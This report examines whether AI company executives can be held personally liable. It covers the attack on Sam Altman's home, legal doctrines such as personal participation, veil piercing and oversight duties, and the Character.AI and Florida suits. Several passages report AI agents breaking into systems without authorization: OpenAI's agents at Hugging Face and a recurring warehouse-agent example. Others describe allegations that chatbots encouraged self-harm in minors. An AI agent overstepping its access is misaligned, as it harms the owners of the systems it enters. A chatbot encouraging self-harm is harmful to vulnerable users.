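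On April 6, 2026, The New Yorker published a long profile of Sam Altman based on interviews with more than 100 people with firsthand knowledge of how he did business. By Mother Jones's account, a few defended him, but most called him power-hungry and manipulative. The profile also described him as "unconstrained by truth" and as having a "sociopathic lack of concern" for consequences. Altman called the article "incendiary". Journalists have good reason to investigate his character, because OpenAI's board dismissed him over candor in 2023 and testimony about his candor is relevant to whether anyone can hold him to account. Such testimony is much less useful for deciding who caused a specific harm, since even an honest chief executive can release a dangerous model, and dishonesty doesn't show that a chief executive was involved.

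Lawsuits and hearings also focus attention on individuals. Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit. The case raised the question of what a charity may do with its assets, but most spectators saw it as a quarrel between Musk and Altman.

Congress usually hears from one person per company. When Altman testified in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run the AI regulator they were discussing, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. In January 2024, at a hearing on social media and children, Senator Josh Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologize to the families sitting behind him. Zuckerberg stood, turned to them and said he was sorry for what they had been through. The hearing let the families face an executive in person, but his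 apology could hardly explain how thousands of employees had designed and run the service.

Some of the most important lawsuits do not name company leaders as defendants. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four campaign groups in November, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies of unfair competition but names no chief executive. California sued OpenAI the same month over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI has conceded only that, in hindsight, early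 signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Both suits ask a court to change how companies behave, so it makes sense to direct the order at the companies. Other suits name Altman, but lawyers who can choose any defendant don't always want the most famous one.

### The attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, at about 3:37 a.m., a man threw an incendiary device at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. At about 5:00 a.m., the same man allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. This account comes from *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's (2026) sworn statement supporting the federal charges.

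The suspect is Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Police found him carrying a document. According to Villalobos, he said in it that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he advocated that others kill too. The document discussed "our impending extinction" and listed apparent board members and chief executives of AI companies, as well as investors. Its author evidently understood that many people were building AI, but went to the home of the best-known one. Killing Altman would not have stopped OpenAI or its competitors.

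Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which legally includes incendiary devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists a sentence of five to 20 years for the first offence and up to 10 for the second. The department said it would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

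On April 14 a state judge called him a danger to the public and ordered him held in custody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which treatment can replace prosecution. His public defender said the defense was not pursuing diversion for now. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. No trial or conviction has been reported, and he is presumed innocent.

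There is little good evidence for a second attack two days later, though many accounts mention one, including Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) says that shots may have been fired from a car in Altman's neighborhood early on April 12 and that two people were detained, but it doesn't mention Altman. OpenAI told Fox News that the incident had no connection to him and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home. This denial is fairly convincing, since the company had no obvious reason to play down an incident that Altman had good reason to find frightening.

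### Whose words were to blame

Hours after the fire, Altman published a blog post about it. "There was an incendiary article about me a few days ago," he wrote, adding that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Mother Jones called the suggested link between the fire and the article, a New Yorker profile, unsubstantiated.

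What is known about the suspect counts against the idea that the profile prompted the attack. Fortune (2026) quotes a message linked to him from December 3, 2025, four months before the profile came out: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." It was posted on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Before the attack he also told a podcast reporter that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Longview Investigations, whose team had asked him to explain his posts about violence. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Villalobos mentions no article, though she says she left out facts she didn't need for the charges. The profile could still have affected when he acted, but there is no public evidence that he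 read it.

A week after the attack, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticized both "doomers" and people who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes, and said AI companies should explain the benefits better. Angelo connects his remarks to the industry's predictions about jobs. Those predictions may well explain some of the hostility in the polls, but the known parts of the suspect's document are about extinction, not jobs.

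Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that Altman and his fellow chief executives had been talking about extinction for a decade, and asks why they are surprised when the public believes them. This is a strong reply to Altman but a slightly weaker explanation of the attack. There is some evidence that leaders' warnings reached the suspect. Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site and not a strong source, reports that a Substack newsletter in his name cited public figures' warnings about AI and called Altman a pathological liar. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when reporters asked about the account in April, the FBI said it still had work to do on that material.

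Even if he got his fear from Altman, Musk or the researchers who make the same argument, his plan to kill executives did not come from any statement quoted here. Many people have heard that AI could cause human extinction, and almost none have attacked anyone. People who believe in a danger arguably have a duty to describe it, and it would be strange to blame them for doing so in measured terms because one listener turned violent. This defense applies to both Altman's warnings and his critics'.

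The column also argues that companies make people angrier when they fight attempts to regulate them, and that people who think voting can restrain AI companies are less likely to turn to violence. This is plausible in general, but the only hint that it applies to this suspect is a remark by his public defender, Diamond Ward. She told reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger from AI, according to the Associated Press (2026). Perhaps he lost hope in those measures. However, his lawyer has an obvious reason to emphasize them, and the complaint does not mention lobbying.

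Other commentators blamed the safety movement, and some called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI condemned the violence in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said the suspect had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It told Fortune that none contained an explicit call to violence. On the server of another group, Stop AI, he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, which suggests he knew he was at odds with the people around him. The president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). These groups may have shaped his beliefs about AI, but there is no sign that they encouraged him to hurt anyone.

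The remaining explanation is illness. Ward said in July that the accused man was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. In April, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, had said that there was no evidence of mental health issues and that the man understood "what he believed his mission to be". OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes the FBI's Matt Cobo calling the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". Planning doesn't rule out psychosis. The diagnosis that came up in July makes Jenkins's early certainty look premature, but it doesn't establish that the man was psychotic on April 10.

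A long-standing fear of extinction, possibly made worse by illness, explains this evidence better than anything published that week. Altman wrote his post within hours of an attempt on his life and welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate" in it, so it would be harsh to call it a calculated maneuver. But if people came to believe that critical reporting gets executives attacked, that belief would shield executives from scrutiny, including scrutiny they deserve.

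### Threats, guards and access

There were other threats besides the attack. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, draws on records of incidents in San Francisco. On April 15, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope bearing a top executive's name and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

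The Journal describes a surge in violent rhetoric and threats. Axios had written in April that there was "no clear trend" of violence related to AI. The two can both be right, because threats are far more common than attacks. But "several" is not a rate, and without a count from earlier years, it is impossible to say how much the danger has grown. Publicity after April also probably made people more willing to report threats. Angelo quotes online comments applauding violence, such as "He's not scared enough", but a handful of comments can't show how many people approve of it, and the 46% of voters with a negative view of AI were not asked about violence.

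Figures on security spending are firmer, but they cover much more than AI. According to a report by the Conference Board, a research group, and the data firm ESGAUGE, cited by Mother Jones, the top 10% of corporate spenders paid an average of $1.2 million a year to protect their executives. Meta raised its annual security allowance for Zuckerberg and his family from $10 million to $14 million in February 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old, so that increase can't have been a response to the anger of 2026. The day after the attack, OpenAI was advertising four jobs in corporate security, but that may only mean that a fast-growing company needed guards.

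It is harder to tell whether executives have become less accessible. The Journal reports that leaders of large and small companies are reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products, but it gives no count of cancelled appearances. Having guards does not in itself make executives less accountable, but people would have fewer chances to ask them to explain their decisions if they began to avoid open meetings and unfriendly interviews.

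Altman initially responded by publishing a blog post with a photograph of his husband and their child, which he hoped might discourage another attacker. The experiments on identified offenders conflict too much to show whether such a photograph would.

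## When the law holds an executive personally liable

An officer who injures somebody while working for a company is personally liable, just as a delivery driver who hits a pedestrian is liable even though the employer is liable too. People who are angry with a founder often assume that the company shields its officers from every claim, probably because they are thinking of limited liability. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose the money they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts, and it doesn't excuse anyone's own wrongs.

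Executives still rarely pay damages themselves. Claimants have trouble proving what an individual executive did or knew, and when they succeed, the company or its insurer usually pays. US law provides several grounds for holding an executive personally liable, and an executive who isn't liable on one may be liable on another.

### An officer's own wrongs

Under the personal participation rule, an officer who takes part in, authorizes or directs a wrongful act is liable for it, even when acting for the company. Holding the office isn't enough to make an officer liable. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the particular officer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm.

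A leading case is Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1986. After a burglary, a woman in a condominium complex put up outdoor lights. The board ordered her to remove them, and an intruder attacked her on the night she cut the power to them. The court allowed her to sue the individual directors as well as the association, because she alleged that they knew of the danger and made the decision themselves.

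Officers usually reply that they had no part in the wrong, or that they behaved reasonably given what they knew. California courts are also more reluctant to hold officers liable when their carelessness caused only financial loss.

This is the rule that best fits an AI executive who ignores a warning. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a developer can be negligent even if nobody intended or predicted what its model did, as long as the danger was foreseeable. The paper is about companies, but a chief executive who read the warehouse memo and released the agent anyway arguably took part in the company's negligence. The memo described a break-in, so it would be hard to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

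The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. Negligence law mainly protects people and property, and the firms that lost their slots suffered only delayed deliveries. The warehouse company has a better claim if a court treats its altered booking system as damaged property.

### Reaching an owner

Piercing the corporate veil removes limited liability itself, by making an owner pay what the company owes. Each state has its own test. In Florida, where a court let one of the first lawsuits over a chatbot user's suicide go ahead, the claimant has to prove three elements:

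1. The owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence.
2. The owner used the company fraudulently or for some other improper purpose.
3. That misuse caused the claimant's loss.

Many claims fail on the second element, improper conduct. In Dania Jai-Alai Palace v. Sykes (1984), the Florida Supreme Court held that complete control over a company does not make an owner liable for its debts without improper conduct. Owners can therefore defend themselves by showing that the company was a real business with its own accounts and enough money to operate, even if they controlled all its decisions. Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes at Meta would not by itself let the company's creditors collect from him.

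A large AI developer with outside investors is a poor candidate for this treatment, and an executive who owns few shares is a worse one. A better candidate is someone who sets up a shell company to run risky agents, empties its bank account as fast as money comes in, and leaves nothing for victims.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

Most crimes require proof of a guilty mind, which prosecutors find hard to establish against the head of a large organization. The law firm Venable (2017) describes a Justice Department memo that said this is partly because corporate decisions are often "diffuse" and senior executives are often "insulated" from daily work. The responsible corporate officer doctrine removes the need to prove a guilty mind for certain offences against public health and safety.

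The doctrine's modern form comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). A company in Buffalo repackaged drugs and shipped them under its own label, and some were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president. An appeals court reversed the conviction, reasoning that he could be guilty only if the company was a front for him. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress had put the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", who can at least find out what is happening, rather than on helpless consumers.

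Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Park* (1975), prosecutors must show that the officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and failed to do so. The main defense is that the officer was "powerless" to prevent it.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse, and in late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in another one in Baltimore. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The prosecutor told the jury that this system had failed three times and that Park was the person who could have changed it. The jury convicted him, and he was fined $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and held that the jury could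 hear about the Philadelphia letter because it showed that Park had reason to doubt his subordinates.

Executives began to worry more about the doctrine when judges sent people to prison under it. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences and $100,000 fines for Jack DeCoster, who owned an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer. Their eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty but said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated, and nothing in the record showed otherwise. But tests of their barns and hens had been positive for years, and they had tested their eggs only once before July 2010.

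Judges disagree about how much fault the doctrine requires. In *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, the Eighth Circuit majority held that the DeCosters were liable for their own negligence, not for what their employees did. Judge Gruender joined the judgment on that basis, but agreed with the dissenting judge that imprisoning someone purely for another person's violation would raise serious constitutional concerns. In practice the doctrine keeps two of the three conditions for blame, control and duty, and relaxes the third, knowledge. Prosecutors needn't prove that the officer knew, though the officers in both *Park* and *DeCoster* had received warnings.

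Such cases are uncommon. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* describes them as rare in the three decades after *Park*, until executives of the drug company Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty in the late 2000s. They may become rarer. The White House's *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, an executive order of May 2025, calls strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and encourages agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. Faegre Drinker's *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes* concludes that the order's effect on the doctrine is not yet known.

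The doctrine also depends on a statute. Food and drug law is the classic example, and the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act both mention "any responsible corporate officer". Shook, Hardy & Bacon, another law firm, notes that most environmental crimes still require a guilty mind. No comparable federal statute covers AI agents in general, but food and drug law also covers medical devices, which can include diagnostic software. An executive whose company sells an AI program for detecting lung cancer may therefore face a criminal risk that an executive selling a general-purpose agent does not.

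### Failing to watch the company

Directors and officers owe duties to their company, including a duty to oversee it. If they breach that duty, the claim belongs to the company, so any damages go to the company and not to the people its product hurt. A board seldom sues its own members, so shareholders usually have to sue on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit.

The standard comes from Caremark, a 1996 decision in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Shareholders can argue that the directors utterly failed to set up a system for reporting problems, or that they had one and consciously ignored the red flags it raised. Either way, shareholders must prove bad faith, and even serious carelessness is not enough. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) quotes the test that directors were "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs".

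Shareholders of Blue Bell Creameries met that standard at the first stage of their case, Marchand v. Barnhill. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) reports that listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk an ice cream maker faces. According to Jones Day (2019), the court said that a board must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to create such a system.

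In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders alleged that the company's former head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. An officer is generally responsible only for red flags in their own area, so the duty is narrow for a head of human resources and very broad for a chief executive.

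Five weeks later the same judge dismissed the whole case. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains why. Shareholders must normally ask the board to sue before they can sue on the company's behalf, unless the directors are too compromised to decide fairly. These directors had responded to the harassment in good faith, so they faced little risk of liability and could have decided fairly whether to sue the officer. An officer can escape a suit because the board behaved well. The judge also held that the directors' response did not have to succeed, as long as they made an honest attempt.

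An AI developer's board would struggle to argue that the safety of its models is a side issue. The board in the warehouse case receives a one-page summary of risks each quarter, which may be feeble but is more than Blue Bell's directors allegedly had. The safety memo is stronger evidence against the chief executive who read it. But weighing a warning and deciding wrongly is not bad faith, so shareholders would need evidence that the executive didn't care.

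### Signing a false report

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to certify those reports personally. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the law's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was willful.

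The obvious defense is ignorance, and it worked in the first trial of a chief executive under this provision. Five former finance chiefs of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, pleaded guilty over a huge accounting fraud. Richard Scrushy, the company's founder and chief executive, said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. Four years later, in a civil suit with a lower standard of proof, a judge found him responsible and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

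Certification matters to AI safety only indirectly, because executives certify what the company tells investors, not whether its products are safe. Suppose the warehouse agent's developer is publicly traded, and its annual report states that no agent has ever broken into a connected system. A chief executive who signed that report after reading the memo could be in serious legal trouble, even if the agent never harmed anyone.

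### Who ends up paying

Delaware companies can reduce these risks with exculpation clauses, which bar damages for breaching the duty of care. The state allowed them for directors in 1986 and for senior officers in 2022, though the company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, can still seek damages from officers. The clauses don't cover bad faith, so they don't protect anyone against whom shareholders prove an oversight claim. They also don't limit claims by outsiders such as the warehouse company, which never agreed to them.

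Indemnification, the company's promise to pay an executive's legal costs and losses, is more useful against claims by outsiders. In Delaware a company may pay a judgment or fine if the executive acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. A negligent executive will often qualify. In a derivative suit the company can generally pay only legal expenses, because otherwise it would win damages from the executive and then pay them back.

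Directors' and officers' insurance fills much of that gap. One part of a typical policy pays executives directly when the law forbids the company to pay or the company is bankrupt. Policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, but only after a court's final ruling, so until then the insurer pays for lawyers and often for a settlement. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found in 2006 that outside directors of US public companies had paid from their own pockets in only 13 cases in 25 years. Executives' risk is probably higher, because they are closer to the wrongdoing than outside directors.

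Some insurers are now trying to avoid AI claims. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any use, development or deployment of AI, intended for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The availability of these exclusions doesn't show how many companies have accepted them. An AI developer would have little reason to buy a policy that excluded its entire business, so the danger may be greater for businesses such as the furniture wholesaler, whose managers might not notice the clause.

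An executive without insurance would depend entirely on the company's promise to indemnify them. That promise is worth a lot at a company the size of Google, but nothing at a startup that the same accident has just bankrupted.

### When nobody intended the break-in

An AI agent's lack of intent does not block a negligence claim, because the claim concerns what people did before the agent acted. It can block a criminal charge under the main US hacking statute, which requires intent. In the warehouse case, the agent got in without permission, but nobody can prosecute it because it isn't a legal person, and the chief executive never intended the break-in.

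Prosecutors might try to charge an executive over a crime the company committed. US law holds a company criminally responsible for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, and an officer who helped cause the company's crime can also be guilty. But Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that holding the company responsible in this way requires a human with a guilty mind, and concludes that no offence squarely fits the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If the company committed no crime, an officer can't be guilty of helping to cause one.

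The AI agent's lack of intent would not protect an executive who ordered a break-in. Federal law also punishes a person who willfully causes someone else to perform a criminal act, and a court would probably treat the agent as a tool. Liability is less clear for an executive who merely accepted the risk of a break-in. Even an executive who arranged not to hear about the risk may escape this charge, because deliberate ignorance can substitute for knowledge but less easily for intention.

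An oversight claim may also be weaker if an agent's break-in isn't technically illegal. Delaware judges are more willing to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. In 2009, for example, they dismissed claims that Citigroup's board should have foreseen its losses on subprime mortgages. A board could therefore describe the break-in as a business risk that went badly. A court might not accept this, particularly if the company had broken other laws, but shareholders would have to argue against it.

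Slabe proposes a new offence for companies. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's AI system caused serious harm, but not that the software or the company's directors intended it. The company would be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The offence wouldn't apply to executives, though Slabe expects a company's conviction to damage their careers and reputations.

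### The warehouse executive's risks

The table applies each route to the developer's chief executive.

| Route | What the other side must prove | Who could bring the case | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal participation | The executive carelessly approved the release although a break-in was foreseeable | The warehouse company and, with more difficulty, the firms that lost slots | The developer or its insurer |
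| Piercing the corporate veil | The executive owned and dominated the developer, misused it and so caused the loss | Anyone the developer owes damages | The executive, as owner |
| Responsible corporate officer | The executive had the power to prevent a public welfare offence; no such offence covers this break-in | Federal prosecutors | The executive, though the developer might reimburse a fine |
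| Oversight | The executive in bad faith set up no reporting system or ignored red flags | The developer, or shareholders on its behalf | The insurer, if the case settles |
| False certification | The executive knew that a report to the SEC was false | The SEC or federal prosecutors | The executive |
| Hacking statute | The executive intended the unauthorized access | Federal prosecutors, or victims in a civil suit | The executive |

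An executive's liability depends largely on whether they saw the safety memo. An executive who read it and released the agent on schedule is most exposed to the claim in the first row, for which the developer would probably pay. If a manager withheld the memo, almost every claim against the executive fails. The responsible corporate officer doctrine would be the exception if Congress ever applied it to AI agents, because Park was held liable even though he had relied on a trusted manager.

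The executive who told the safety team to stop sending memos is in a worse position than either. A court could find them negligent based on what they should have known, and shareholders could use the instruction as evidence that the executive consciously decided not to monitor the company.

### How English law differs

English courts also hold directors liable for their own wrongs, but are more reluctant to do so for careless advice. In Williams v Natural Life Health Foods (1998), the House of Lords held that a company's managing director was not liable for its negligent business forecasts because he had not personally accepted responsibility toward the customers. In Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that directors who cause their company to infringe a trademark are jointly liable only if they knew the essential facts that made the act wrongful. An AI company's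 chief executive who never saw a safety memo could similarly argue that they did not know the essential facts.

English law is stricter about exculpation. The Companies Act 2006 voids any clause that excuses a director from liability to the company for negligence, although the company may still buy insurance. To convict a company of a crime, prosecutors traditionally had to find a guilty person senior enough to count as its "directing mind". Parliament has widened this to cover senior managers acting within their authority. It has also made large organizations liable for failing to prevent fraud by people who act for them, unless they had reasonable procedures in place. Slabe's proposal is based on that offence.

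### A forecast that personal fault will fade

In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a European Corporate Governance Institute working paper, Petrin (2026) expects these routes to personal liability to matter less in the long run. Company liability has traditionally depended on finding a person whose wrong the law can attribute to the company. Petrin argues that as AI systems act more independently, there will often be no such person, so courts should ask whether the enterprise as a whole took reasonable care. Managers would answer for the systems and controls they set up and much less for individual decisions, and their personal fault would play "a marginal role".

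Some US courts already accept "collective scienter", which combines what different employees knew and treats the total as the company's knowledge. In the warehouse case, the safety staff knew about the earlier break-in and someone else scheduled the release. Such a court could find that the company knew the danger when it released the agent, without deciding whether the chief executive had read the memo.

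The rest of the argument is less well supported. Petrin surveys recent cases and finds that courts look at how organizations behaved. A tribunal in British Columbia, for example, held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. But most claimants sue companies because companies have money, so these cases are little evidence of how courts would treat an executive sued alongside the company.

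Petrin also concedes that true gaps are likely to be rare, because harm can usually be traced to people's failures in design, training, testing or supervision. The difficulty is that many people contribute, but that was also true long before AI and never abolished personal liability. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) similarly finds that AI fits traditional law better than many people assume. *Acting with AI* (2026), by contrast, emphasizes agents whose harmful path it describes as neither fully chosen by the user nor specifically foreseen by the developer, but even then somebody decided how much freedom to give the agent.

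Petrin's own reasoning suggests that managers will face a greater risk of liability in the near term. Petrin argues that each successful lawsuit against a company serves as a warning to its directors, who can't ignore the next one. After a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked how their boards would respond. A board that did nothing would make a later oversight claim much easier. Recent changes in the law have been mixed. Delaware extended the oversight duty to officers only months after it let companies protect them from some claims for carelessness.

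The forecast is more convincing about the distant future. If AI systems come to make most business decisions better than people, it will be odd to ask whether a chief executive personally made a good one. Courts have not reached that point. In a 2026 case about directors' duties, Australia's Federal Court warned against relying on AI summaries instead of reading board papers, and said that ethical judgment "rests with directors, not machines".

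Petrin (2026), in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, expects courts eventually to judge managers solely by the systems and safeguards they put in place. Fault would still be personal under that test. Park lost because his system for keeping warehouses clean had failed before and he hadn't changed it. In the warehouse case, a court would ask whether the chief executive had set up a sound way for safety warnings to reach the top.

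## Lawsuits that name AI founders and chief executives

Few people who run AI companies have had to answer claims like these in court. The best-known lawsuits concern chatbots and name Sam Altman and the two founders of the chatbot company Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. As of early December 2026, no reported ruling had decided whether any of the three was personally liable.

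### The founders of Character.AI

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. That October she sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and unfair trade practices.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarizes the plaintiff's allegations about the founders. They built a chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They then left to start a company, where they "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the new model and directed the staff. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired them both.

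The founders objected that they lived outside Florida and the court had no jurisdiction over them. Without jurisdiction, the court couldn't decide any claim against them, even one under the personal participation rule, which seems to fit founders who wrote the product's code. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the Constitution's due process clause gave the court jurisdiction over the founders. She argued instead that they were the company's alter egos, so the court's jurisdiction over the company extended to them. This is an unusual use of the veil-piercing test, because its purpose is to establish jurisdiction over the owners.

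In May 2025 the judge left the "alter ego" theory undecided. Garcia's complaint never used that phrase, and the founders said they hadn't known she was relying on the theory, so their sworn statements didn't address it. The judge thought some of Garcia's allegations "conceivably could support" it, including one that the Google deal had left behind "a shell of a company". She denied the founders' motion for the time being, let Garcia gather evidence on jurisdiction and allowed the founders to file again in 90 days. Garcia's lawyers called this a refusal to dismiss the founders, which is literally true but misleading, because the founders were still contesting jurisdiction that August.

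The judge was much more definite about Google, holding that Garcia had alleged enough to sue the company for supplying part of a defective product and for aiding Character Technologies' wrongdoing. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

In January 2026 Garcia and families who had sued in other states agreed to settle with the company, the founders and Google. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders don't know whether the founders paid anything. The settlement left open whether the founders were the company's alter egos and whether a Florida court could hear claims against them, and no judge decided whether writing a model's code makes someone liable for what the model later generates for a child.

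Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and both founders in state court that same week. The state relied mainly on its consumer protection and privacy laws, and alleged that the chatbots had encouraged self-harm and exposed minors to sexual content. The company says it takes users' safety very seriously. Garcia's settlement doesn't bind Kentucky, but the state may face the same problem with jurisdiction, since the founders don't live there either. A claimant can avoid this problem by suing in the founder's home state, where courts always have jurisdiction over residents.

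### Florida's ten counts

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued several OpenAI companies and Altman in a state court on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks to hold Altman "personally liable" for his alleged "reckless and willful conduct". Nine of its ten counts name him.

| Count | Claim | What the state alleges | Names Altman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | Offering a dangerous product without enough testing, warnings or age checks | Yes |
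| 2 | Unconscionable practices | Giving users, including children, take-it-or-leave-it terms for an unsafe product | Yes |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | Calling ChatGPT safe and capable while knowing it was often wrong or dangerous | Yes |
| 4 | Unfair practices with children's data | Collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | Yes |
| 5 | Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care in design, testing and warnings | Yes |
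| 6 | Gross negligence | Consciously disregarding the danger to life and safety | Yes |
| 7 | Strict liability for design | Selling a product less safe than ordinary consumers expect | Yes |
| 8 | Strict liability for failure to warn | Not telling users about known hazards | Yes |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Assuring families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers | No, only OpenAI |
| 10 | Public nuisance | Harming public health and safety | Yes |

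The complaint doesn't explain why the fraud count leaves Altman out. One statement that count relies on, that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", appeared on OpenAI's company account, so perhaps the state had no similar statement from Altman himself. The strict liability counts are also a weak basis for suing him, because such liability normally falls on whoever makes or sells a product, and he can argue that only the company made or sold ChatGPT.

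The first four counts rest on Florida's consumer protection act. In KC Leisure v. Haber (2008), a Florida appeals court held that someone suing an individual under that act must allege that the individual took a direct part in the wrongdoing. This may be why the complaint uses "personally" so often. It alleges that Altman "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment of ChatGPT" and has "personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit". These allegations broadly describe a chief executive's job, without identifying a particular feature he chose or what he knew about it.

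Florida makes a more specific allegation about GPT-4o, the model that several of the people in the complaint were using. It says OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before, which left one week for safety testing that should have taken months. When safety staff asked for more time, the state alleges, "Altman personally overruled them". If Florida can prove this, Altman would be in a similar position to the executive in the warehouse case who read the memo and released the agent on schedule.

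The complaint gives little support for it, though. The only source it cites there is an article quoting an employee, who complains that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and the quotation doesn't mention Altman. The state also makes all its allegations, except those about public statements, "upon information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but has no first-hand knowledge.

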